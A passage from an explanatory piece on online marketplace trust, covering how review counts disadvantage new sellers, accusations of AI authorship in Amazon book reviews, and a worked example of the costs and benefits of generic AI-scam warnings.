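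Reviews create a similar barrier. According to Murphy, 47% of people won't use a business with fewer than 20 reviews, and only 9% would use one with five or fewer. An Airbnb study cited in *First Impressions* found that the number of reviews affected how trustworthy a user seemed more than the average rating did. New sellers therefore struggle to attract the customers who would write their first reviews. A cheat can buy 20 reviews in a week, while an honest newcomer may wait months to get that many. A stricter standard could therefore keep out more honest newcomers than cheats unless platforms are good at catching paid reviews.

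Cui and colleagues also suggest that a shift towards reputation may favour established freelancers over newcomers. Reputation may be a poor substitute for the information that employers lost, because many capable workers don't yet have much of a track record. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics shown on the site explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability.

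The evidence for such a shift in shopping is still indirect. If it is happening, new shops should have to spend more on advertising or offer bigger discounts to win each first-time customer, and the increase should be smaller where a platform guarantees the purchase. A growing market share for large retailers would be weaker evidence, because their lower prices and faster delivery could also explain it.

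### Can suspicion go too far?

Some people already blame AI for work they dislike. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book. For books about generative AI, the share was 13 out of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing, which people also produce without AI.

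The accusations don't always show in a book's rating. The book that attracted them most often still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia collected the reviews that Amazon displays first, which are the ones readers find most helpful, so accusations of AI authorship may be less common among critical reviews as a whole.

Knowing that some content comes from AI can also reduce trust in the rest. Dibia describes earlier research in which the trust penalty for AI-written content appeared when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written content. Online marketplaces now contain such a mix, and shoppers can rarely tell which reviews are AI-written. An honest seller who writes her own product descriptions may therefore lose some of shoppers' trust because other sellers use AI to write theirs.

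General warnings about AI scams could add to the problem. Suppose that unfamiliar shops charge $95 for an item that costs $100 at a trusted retailer, and that a warning stops half of 1,000 purchases from such shops. If 2% of the shops are fake, the warning prevents 10 frauds and saves shoppers $950, but shoppers miss 490 genuine bargains worth $2,450, so they end up worse off. If 6% of the shops are fake, the warning prevents 30 frauds and saves $2,850, more than the $2,350 in bargains that shoppers miss. Honest shops lose more than 450 sales in both cases. Advice to pay by a method that offers refunds would protect shoppers from most of the loss without driving them away from genuine shops.
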